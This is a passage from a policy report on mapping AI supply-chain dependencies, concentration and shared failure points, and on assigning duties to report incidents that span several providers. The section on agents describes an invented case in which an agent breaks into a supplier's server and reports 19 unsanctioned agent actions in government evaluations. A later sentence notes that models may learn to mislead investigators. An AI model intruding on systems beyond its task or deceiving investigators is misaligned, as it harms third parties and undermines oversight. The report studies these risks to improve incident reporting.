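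A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then processed each page twice and extracted pairs of related organisations. It labelled each relationship by type, direction, status and part of the industry, and copied the supporting evidence. The dataset now draws on more than 13,000 documents, dated up to October 2026, and contains about 9,700 actors. For their analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped individuals and any actor that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

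The map makes it easy to trace indirect dependencies. According to one document, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, so it depended on both companies. Other documents show that Scale AI had prepared or labelled training data for four competing companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

To validate the data, Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full and could not check four, for instance because a page no longer existed. One was labelled "proposed" when it was already established. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If 5 per cent of the relationships were wrong, a check of 46 would still find at most one error about a third of the time. The check also did not measure how many real relationships were missing from the data.

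#### Central companies

Google has the most links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). But NVIDIA has the most descendants within two steps (1,817), and OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations.

Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which scores how far upstream each organisation is and works even when the network contains loops. When they included only supply relationships, the chip manufacturer TSMC ranked furthest upstream. Several companies that make chips or rent out computing capacity, such as Groq, Crusoe and Broadcom, ranked next. Government buyers were near the bottom.

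TSMC does not appear among the top 15 companies by links, and ASML appears in none of the paper's main rankings, although both are very hard to replace. The factory in the invented network had the same problem. A government that protected the most connected companies first would start with Google and might never get to ASML.

#### Concentration

The table shows how concentrated the links between companies are.

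| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Compute is the most concentrated of the three inputs and data the least. This fits what is known about the suppliers, but the numbers measure reported relationships, not sales. A relationship counts once for every month in which at least one document describes it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI therefore counts 48 times, while a five-year supply contract reported in only one month counts once. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show more concentration.

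The method itself also produces some concentration, because software that searches for 36 names will find those names repeatedly. Cen and colleagues note that 1/HHI for models is 27.6, which is below 36, and take this as a sign of both concentration and good coverage. It is weak evidence for either, because a search that missed most small companies could give the same result.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give mixed evidence. The top 10 per cent's share of links has grown since 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But 1/HHI has also grown, which means the links are spread over a larger effective number of companies. All three can rise together when many newcomers arrive with one or two links each. The gap between large and small companies has widened, but the largest companies do not necessarily hold a greater share of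 all links.

#### Chokepoints

To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm that groups closely linked organisations into communities. One community includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. More than half of all links (55.4 per cent) run between communities. For each organisation, the researchers then counted how many organisations in other communities it links to directly. Google links to 574, OpenAI to 496, Microsoft to 459 and NVIDIA to 443. Within compute alone, NVIDIA links to 165, AMD to 48 and TSMC to 27.

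They infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That is plausible, but the count measures how many communities have members that deal with a company, not what those members would lose without it. NVIDIA scores six times as high as TSMC, yet it relies on TSMC for its chips. A better test would be to remove each company from the map and check which others still had a supplier, though this would require replacement times, which public documents rarely give.

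#### Missing links

The most serious gap is private contracts. Companies announce partnerships and investments to get attention, but have little reason to announce which cloud region runs their safety classifiers or who labels their medical data. The search terms add to this bias because they cover deals rather than everyday purchases. A missing arrow on the map is therefore not evidence that two companies are independent.

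The choice of starting points matters almost as much. Coverage is densest around the 36 model providers where the search started. Starting from chip makers or annotation contractors would have turned up other companies and probably ranked them differently. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and hope to add more starting points.

Their searches were also run in English from San Francisco and could not open pages behind paywalls. The main Yahoo Finance site and TechCrunch together supplied 30 per cent of the pages. The rule that drops any actor with fewer than three appearances protects against the language model's mistakes, but it removes more than half of the actors, which could easily include an obscure company that makes one irreplaceable part.

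Public documents can also be wrong or out of date. On the same day in February 2026, one article reported a plan for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and another reported a deal for about $20 billion. The map records a relationship's status when the document appeared, so an old contract can look current unless a later article reports that it has ended. In a given month, about 80 per cent of the links rest on a single document.

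### Two models in one cloud region

Missing details can matter more than missing companies. Suppose a hospital uses one model and keeps a second, from another developer, as a backup. Each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both models are down at a given moment is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

That comes to about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that both models run in the same cloud region, a group of nearby data centres that is down 0.5 per cent of the time. Each model is still unavailable 1 per cent of the time in total, but about half of that is now due to the region and half to the model's own faults. Both fail whenever the region does, and occasionally their own faults coincide:

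0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.00502, or about 0.5 per cent

The hospital now has no model available for 44 hours a year instead of 53 minutes, about fifty times as long. Its contracts and each developer's reliability record would be the same in both cases.

The dependencies that suppliers share affect downtime much more than the number of suppliers does. Adding a third model in the same region would prevent only about 13 minutes of downtime a year, while moving the backup to an independent region would prevent 43 hours.

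Even a fairly reliable shared component makes a difference. Engineers often use the letter β for the fraction of a system's downtime that comes from shared causes. If each model is unavailable for a fraction u of the time, both are down for roughly:

βu + ((1 − β)u)²

In the example, u is 0.01 and β is 50 per cent. If β were 5 per cent, both models would be down together 0.059 per cent of the time, still about six times as often as if they were independent. The formula also assumes that the models' own faults are unrelated, which is optimistic because when one model fails, its customers may all switch to the other and overload it.

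The hospital could not have identified a common cause of failure from Cen and colleagues' map, because the map's nodes are organisations. The map might show that both developers use Amazon's cloud, but they could be using regions on different continents. It might also show two cloud companies as separate even though they rent space in the same building. Finding common causes requires a map that includes locations, and estimating β also requires records of past outages.

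### Registers, bills of materials and questionnaires

#### The EU's financial registers

Financial regulators already receive some of this information. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Suppliers and other third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

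ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU supervisory authorities use the registers to identify critical suppliers. The authorities collect the registers, then assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in supporting critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers can object before the decision becomes final. With all the registers, the authorities can see how many banks use the same cloud, which no bank can see from its own register. They also avoid the main flaw of counting links because they consider how easily a supplier can be replaced.

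The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical third-party providers under DORA in November 2025, naming 19 companies (HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*). They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The authorities can inspect these companies, request information and make recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

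The United Kingdom has a similar scheme. The Treasury had designated nine critical suppliers by 17 November 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The list includes Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, but no company that mainly develops models. Oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, so it would not automatically extend to a bank's use of a designated company's model. One of the nine, the payments company Form3, runs its services across several clouds at once, which protects it against the loss of any one.

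These registers take work to compile. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, a law firm's briefing, says that firms had to map their dependencies and renegotiate contracts to fill the gaps they found. Much of that work was useful in itself, since a cloud contract with no exit terms, for example, is a real weakness for a bank.

DORA affects frontier developers mainly through their customers. In July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* encouraged financial companies to keep continuously updated inventories that include AI components, and to monitor their dependence on open-source software, outside services and cloud providers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* stresses that this statement puts no new legal duties on AI suppliers. But DORA already requires financial companies to include certain terms in their contracts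 with suppliers, including audit rights, rules on subcontracting and help with moving to another provider. A developer that wants banks as customers therefore has to reveal something about its own suppliers.

#### Lists of components

An AI bill of materials is a list, usually machine-readable, of what went into a system: the base model and its version, the datasets, the software packages, and where each came from. It extends the software bill of materials, which security teams use to find every product that contains a flawed package. If one hospital's dataset turned out to contain wrong doses, a developer could search its bills of materials for that dataset and find each affected model within minutes.

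The developer has to write the bill of materials while it builds the system, because nobody can reliably work out from the finished model what went into it. For a model trained on billions of web pages, the list cannot be both short and complete. It also describes what a system contains, not what keeps it running, so it may omit the cloud region and the electricity supply. A company that uses a hosted model depends on the supplier for the list, which becomes inaccurate if the supplier updates the model without issuing a new list.

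#### Questions to suppliers

A company can also send its suppliers a questionnaire. This requires no new law, and the company can ask about its specific concerns, such as how long recovery would take. But the answers are hard to verify, and a supplier may refuse to name its own suppliers or may not know who supplies them.

The effort of surveying suppliers grows quickly with each step up the chain. If every company has ten important suppliers, tracing three steps takes up to 1,110 questionnaires (10 + 100 + 1,000). If 80 per cent of recipients answer and pass the questions on, only about half of the three-step chains will be complete (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Different customers also ask the same supplier similar questions in different formats. The table compares all four sources.

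| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Thousands of organisations, few private contracts | New documents every month, but old links can linger | Nothing for the companies mapped | Already public |
| Compulsory register | All relevant contracts of the companies covered, often in one sector | As often as the law requires | High at first, lower afterwards | A regulator can hold it in confidence |
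| AI bill of materials | Components of one system | Current if the developer renews it with each version | Low once automated, except for web data | May reveal training data and flawed software |
| Questionnaire | Direct suppliers, sometimes theirs | Dated soon after the reply | High, because every customer asks separately | Depends on the contract |

### A register for frontier developers

A compulsory register would suit frontier developers better than the alternatives, because the most important information is in private contracts and there are few companies to cover. DORA's registers are a useful model, but they start with financial companies, which list their suppliers. They therefore show clearly when many banks use one cloud, but little about what that cloud's other customers depend on. A register for AI should start with the developers and cover their suppliers of compute, data and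 models.

It could be fairly short. A developer would list only suppliers whose failure could stop its service, seriously delay its next model or corrupt its models. For each one it would give:

- what the supplier provides and which models depend on it;
- where the service runs, down to the cloud region or building, and which governments could order it to stop;
- the replacement time, and when the developer last tested it;
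- how much notice the supplier must give before it withdraws, including after a change of ownership;
- the supplier's own critical suppliers, as far as the developer can find out.

Developers should be able to answer "unknown" to the last item. If five developers gave that answer about the same annotation contractor, the regulator would know to ask that contractor. Questionnaires would be more efficient this way, because one regulator could ask each supplier once on behalf of everyone.

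Each organisation and site also needs a standard identifier. Cen and colleagues extracted 15,406 different names from their documents, many of them variants of the same name, and had to decide whether Google DeepMind was separate from Google. A register that treated "AWS" and "Amazon Web Services" as two suppliers would not show that their customers depend on the same company.

Developers should report a change of critical supplier within days and confirm the whole list every three months. An annual register would be too slow, and could have missed the whole dispute over Cursor's access to OpenAI's models.

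The regulator would need a second list to connect developers to the public. Operators of hospitals, power grids and banks would name the AI models behind their essential services, including models inside software they buy. With both lists, officials could tell whether a hospital's main and backup models ran in the same region, and see whom to warn after an incident.

Even this register would be incomplete, because small application makers would appear only if a critical operator named them, and foreign suppliers might not answer questions. Bills of materials would still be better than the register for tracing a corrupt dataset. Public maps could help officials check the register. If a partnership appears in ten news articles but not in a developer's filing, officials should ask the developer about it.

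### What a map would reveal to attackers and competitors

A complete map of dependencies would be a security risk, because a register of shared cloud regions, untested backups and long replacement times would show attackers where to strike. It would also be useful to competitors, who could estimate the size of a developer's next model from the number of chips it has ordered and infer what the model will do from the specialists it hires through annotation contractors.

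Keeping information about dependencies scattered offers some protection, but less than it used to. The European Supervisory Authorities warn that attackers can use AI to map dependencies, find single points of failure and combine several weaknesses. Cen and colleagues mapped thousands of organisations with a search engine and a language model, tools that anyone can use. Attackers may therefore have the only map if defenders do not make one.

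This argument applies mainly to facts that are already public. Attackers can find out that a developer uses Amazon's cloud, but they would find it much harder to learn that the developer's backup has never worked. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to publish a full register, but a weaker reason not to compile one. The EU, for example, published the names of its 19 critical suppliers but not the registers used to identify them.

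The best safeguard is to collect less information. Officials do not need prices, chip orders or descriptions of training tasks to find shared suppliers. As with incident reports, they could inspect the most sensitive details, such as building plans, on the developers' premises. The regulator should keep the register on a separate system, limit access to a few people, record every search and exempt it from public records laws.

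Replacing suppliers' names with codes would give little protection if developers used the same public formula to turn each cloud region into a code. An intruder could apply the formula to every known region and compare the results with the stored codes. There are so few regions that this would take seconds. To prevent it, the regulator would have to add a secret key to the formula and store the key separately from the codes.

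Most people who need the map need it to answer only one question. A hospital choosing a backup model, for example, wants to know whether that model shares a critical component with the hospital's main one. The regulator could answer yes or no without naming the component, and limit how many questions each organisation may ask so that nobody can reconstruct the map from the answers. It could also publish totals, such as how many essential services would lose both their main and backup models if the most heavily used cloud region failed.

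## Who should report when a failure crosses several providers?

A dependency map can show an authority whom to warn, but someone has to report the failure first. The organisation that sees the harm often has no evidence of the cause, and the one with the evidence may be unable to fix the fault. The most workable rule is probably that companies tell their suppliers and customers about a problem, and one of them, usually the model's developer, reports it to the authority. The others should be able to report directly if that company doesn't.

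### Harm, evidence and repair

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe how companies in an AI supply chain can blame each other when a product fails. The product's maker can blame an update to the underlying model, while the model's developer can blame the way the maker integrated it. The researchers call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which support desks may pass an injured customer from one company to the next.

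They also distinguish between halting, correcting, compensating for and preventing harm. Different organisations are often responsible for these four responses. A hospital can stop using a faulty model immediately, but only the developer can retrain it, and the company that supplied bad data may owe compensation.

Experts described the same problem at a closed meeting in London in December 2025, part of the Athens Roundtable run by the non-profit The Future Society. The 36 participants included staff from frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the discussion, though its points are not a consensus. Only the companies that use a model see its effects, but they lack the developer's knowledge of how it works. Confidentiality clauses typically stop each side from seeing the other's data, so nobody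 can establish whether a fault began in the original model, in the fine-tuning or in the finished product.

Participants also thought that people discover incidents too late, mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Even then, investigators frequently can't tell which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is in use. The summary gives no figures for these claims, so they are best read as informed opinion. The summary recommends that the law set minimum duties for each role in the chain, but leaves open who should report what.

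### A tampered dataset

An invented case shows why it is hard to decide who should report. A data supplier sells a dataset for training models to read documents. It contains scanned invoices and medical letters, each with a typed copy. In January an intruder moves the decimal point in 6,000 of the 2 million typed copies, all of which share one page layout. A developer buys the dataset and trains version 4.2 of its model on it. A cloud company hosts the model. From 1 May a hospital uses the model to summarise referral letters and a bank uses it to read invoices.

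| Organisation | What it learns, and when | What it doesn't know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 12 May: a summary gives ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist corrects it | The cause, and whether others have the problem | Stop using the model |
| Bank | 20 May: it has paid ten times the right amount on 14 invoices | The cause, and whether others have the problem | Stop using the model and recover the money |
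| Data supplier | 3 June: its access logs reveal the intrusion | Which models learned from the altered records | Send its customers a clean copy |
| Developer | Only what the others tell it | That the data is corrupt | Restore version 4.1 and retrain |
| Cloud company | Nothing, because the service never falters | That the answers are wrong | Stop version 4.2 within minutes |

By 20 May these organisations together have enough information to suspect version 4.2, and by 3 June they have enough to explain the errors, but no single organisation has all of it. The supplier has also sold the same dataset to another developer, whose customers have not noticed anything yet.

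### Four ways to allocate the duty

Suppose the law makes both the tampering and the wrong figures reportable, which few current rules do. The table shows what each way of allocating the duty would produce if everyone complied. The last row adds a duty for customers to tell their suppliers about errors.

| Rule | Reports to the authority | Required notices between companies | Earliest likely official warning |
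|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer reports | Developer, about 4 June, if the supplier tells it | None | 4 June, or never |
| Everyone reports what they know | Hospital, 12 May; bank, 20 May; supplier, 3 June; developer, once it learns of the problem | None | 20 May |
| The first to discover reports | Hospital, 12 May | None | Uncertain, because one wrong dose shows no pattern |
| Suppliers notify customers, and a lead company reports | Each developer, 4 June | Supplier to both developers, 3 June; developers to cloud companies and customers, 4 June | 4 June |
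| The same, but customers also notify suppliers | Developer, 21 May, with an update on 4 June; the other developer, 4 June | As above, plus hospital to developer, 12 May, and bank to developer, 20 May | 21 May |

Making only the developer report is the cheapest option, and the rules for frontier developers in California and the EU largely take this approach. But the developer then depends on what others choose to tell it. A supplier that fears losing its contract may quietly replace the corrupt files, leaving neither developer with anything to report. A developer also has a reason to make complaints hard to submit, since it doesn't have to report what it doesn't know.

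If everyone reports, the authority could connect the hospital's report with the bank's two weeks before the supplier finds the intrusion. But if 2,000 businesses use the model and one in 20 notices an error, the authority receives 100 reports about the same fault, and 100 organisations have paid someone to write them. The Athens participants warned that compulsory systems can attract low-quality reports that companies file only to comply. Businesses would also be tempted to break the law by not reporting a fault, because they could assume that others already had.

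Requiring a report only from the first organization to discover the problem would avoid most of the duplication, but in this case the hospital finds an error and the supplier later finds its cause, so there is no single moment of discovery. If the hospital's report satisfies everyone's duty, the supplier never has to disclose the intrusion, which is the most useful fact in the case. The rule also gives every organization a reason to wait for another to report, and the bank can't tell whether it is first because it doesn't know about the hospital.

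A lead company with a duty to notify customers would give the authority a few complete reports instead of 100 partial ones, and the other developer would get a warning. The burden falls mainly on companies that have to keep an accurate list of their customers. The main danger is that a warning stops partway down the chain, as a supplier questionnaire can on its way up, but the lead company may also decide to say nothing.

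### A lead company and a fallback

Notices should go in both directions. If a hospital sends its supplier a short message about a tenfold dose, the developer may notice that the bank has the same problem. These messages should have a lower threshold than official reports. The European Commission (2025) points out in draft guidance that the AI Act does not define an ordinary incident. Nobody would therefore have to report the dose that the pharmacist corrected, even though the developer needs to hear about it.

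The developer is the best default lead for faults in a hosted model because it can compare complaints from all its customers and knows what went into each version. It should lead until another organisation agrees in writing to take over. Otherwise the companies could spend the first week arguing about who caused the error. For the same reason, the reporting deadline should run from the first credible notice, even if no one has proved the cause.

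The EU already has a model for the fallback. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, the provider's reporting duties pass to a company using a high-risk system if that company can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours. National authorities then have seven days after a notification to take appropriate measures. These rules will not apply until the delayed high-risk provisions start. A hospital using such a system could hardly carry out a developer's investigation, so its fallback duty should cover only what it knows.

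An official case number would make the fallback easy to operate. When the developer reports, the authority issues a number, and the developer sends it to everyone who told it about the problem. A hospital that has not received a number after a day reports directly to the authority.

Contracts must not prevent any of this. The Future Society recommends voiding non-disclosure agreements where they would stop someone from reporting AI hazards to the competent authorities. The same should apply to commercial contracts, so that a supplier can't cite confidentiality as a reason for not warning a developer. The Future Society also wants protection from competition law for companies that share safety information, which would help if the two developers needed to compare the corrupt records.

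### Shared identifiers

Reports are hard to connect if each organisation describes the problem in its own words. The hospital might complain about its "letter assistant", the bank about its "invoice reader" and the supplier about "batch 17". An authority could join their accounts if every report used the same identifiers for the model, its version, the dataset and the supplier:

1. The hospital's and the bank's notices both name version 4.2, so the authority asks the developer about it.
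2. The developer's records list batch 17 among the training data for version 4.2 and for a new model still in training.
3. The supplier's records list everyone who bought batch 17, including the other developer.
4. The other developer finds the batch in its own records and identifies which of its models learned from it.

The authority can now warn the customers of both developers, including those who have not yet seen an error. The developer building the new model can also remove the bad records before finishing it.

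A hosted model should return its exact version with every answer, and the hospital's software should record that version. A product name is not enough to identify the model, because several companies may sell the same model under different names, and a developer may change a hosted model without changing its name.

For datasets, the supplier can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Moving one decimal point in the file changes the code. The supplier could send customers the codes for the clean and altered files, and each developer could check within minutes which file it received. This works only if developers record the code on delivery, because they usually filter the data and merge it with other material before training, which also changes the code.

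Shared identifiers would let officials add up incidents that are individually too small to report, which would help close one of the gaps that Schwab and colleagues found in many countries. Matching identifiers don't prove a common cause, however. If thousands of businesses use version 4.2, two of them will sometimes have unrelated problems in the same week. Officials should therefore question the developer about a match before concluding that it is at fault.

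### Open-weight models

If the developer had published the weights of version 4.2, the hospital could have run the model on its own computers. The developer would then have no logs of the wrong doses and might not know that the hospital was using the model.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should extend along the whole deployment chain. They make this argument in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University.

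When an identifiable organisation runs an open-weight model, that organisation should lead the reporting. The EU AI Act already moves some duties in this direction. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. The Future Society notes that such companies often lack the expertise to judge whether their changes count as substantial. A simpler test for incident reporting would be who runs the model.

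The developer should keep some responsibility too. It could provide an address for reports, post a warning where people download the weights and publish a corrected version. If the download platform records which account holders downloaded the faulty file, it could email them. None of this would reach people who got a copy from someone else. A public warning should leave out which page layout triggers the error, since attackers could exploit it.

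Reporting is hardest when a criminal runs the model. Matias and Zhang recount that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The person who released such a worm would not report it, and the model's developer and cloud companies might not see it. Victims and security firms would have to report it, probably as an ordinary cyberattack. The Future Society suggests adding standard AI codes to existing reporting systems, which would let victims record that an AI system seemed to be involved.

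### Agents on other people's systems

When an agent breaks into another company's server, as in the Hugging Face breach, the victim may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. A rule that made companies notify only their customers would not cover such a victim.

The operator, the organisation that set the agent running, should have to report the failure even when it is not the developer. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. A law that covered only developers could miss events like these.

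Suppose the bank asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to find them. The bank knows what task it set. The developer may have a record of the agent's exchanges with the model. The supplier sees only an IP address that belongs to the cloud company.

The supplier should be able to send a notice to the cloud company, which would have to forward it to the customer behind the address. The bank, as operator, would then report the intrusion and tell the supplier what the agent did. The developer would add the model version and check whether other customers' agents had behaved the same way. The cloud company would not need to read anyone's data or tell the supplier who its customer is. Otherwise, a competitor could send a false complaint to find out who was using the service. If the bank didn't respond, the authority could ask the cloud company for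 the bank's name.

The supplier should still be free to file its own report on the intrusion. It may be the only organisation that knows which files the agent opened, and it has less reason than the bank to downplay the event.

### Independent channels beyond frontier developers

Matias and Zhang wrote their memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers based on how much computing power and money went into their models. They argue that computing thresholds cannot account for the risk of an agent, which depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A small company can build such an agent without training a frontier model.

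Independence matters because the Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, and standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. They warn that even a careful investigation may go wrong, because reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

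In New York, members of the public will be able to report incidents through the same mechanism as developers, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But they are asked to explain on the form why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the definition concerns frontier models. A nurse who saw a tenfold dose in an app built on a small open-weight model would therefore have no qualifying incident to report. Even if the app used a frontier model, she would be unlikely to know it.

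An independent channel should therefore accept a plain description of what happened from anyone and let its staff classify it. Many complaints would turn out to be user errors or ordinary software bugs. The staff could group the reports by product and version, then ask the operator or developer about any unusual cluster. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, since no developer can see the same pattern.

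### Duplicate duties and the single entry point

Laws on privacy, cybersecurity and finance could also apply to the tampered dataset. In the EU, the data supplier might have to tell a privacy regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the medical letters identified patients. The bank might have to tell its financial supervisor under DORA if the payment errors amounted to a major incident. NIS2 could require the hospital and the cloud company to report, but only for an incident with a significant impact on their services, and a single corrected dose would not qualify. The privacy regulator and the financial supervisor could therefore both receive reports about the same tampering without either learning that a model connected the two cases.

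The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in late 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run one website for reports under NIS2, GDPR, DORA, the CER Directive and the rules on electronic identification. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, the Commission said it expected the site to cut reporting by up to 80 per cent. According to later answers to the Council, companies could complete a report in stages, and ENISA would have 18 months after the law took effect to build the site.

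The law firm Alston & Bird explains that this would change how companies submit reports, but not what they must report or when. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out that it would also leave out AI incidents. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the entry point to include the AI Act, with one template for every law and more consistent deadlines. That would help a developer more than the website alone, because filling in five different forms on one website would save little work.

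In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the central website in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. They argued that companies trust their national cyber response teams, which help victims as well as receiving their reports. They said a European portal would do little for most companies, which operate in only one or a few member states. They also said a central store of incident reports would be a valuable target, and its failure could disrupt reporting across the EU. They suggested an ENISA website that would direct companies to the right national authority without collecting reports. CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, favoured national portals but complained that some governments were trying to reduce these to mere information points too.

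On 21 October, member states agreed on a position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) that keeps national portals. Each country would have its own entry point, supported by an EU information point, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The position also includes measures to harmonise notifications and clarify how to handle cross-border incidents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) adds that companies would have to report a personal data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of the current 72.

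None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position and then negotiate with the Council. The German news site netzpolitik.org expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The AI part of the same package is already in force, but it did not create an entry point for AI incidents.

National portals would not connect the reports in the tampered-dataset case if the bank was German and the hospital French. The six governments' security concern about a central store of reports is reasonable, but the portals could instead share a small index of only the model version, the dataset code, the date and the office that holds the full report. If the German and French reports both listed version 4.2, the index would alert both offices and the AI Office, while the details of the bank's weaknesses stayed in Germany. This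 would require the portals to accept AI incidents and the forms for banks and hospitals to include a field for the model version.
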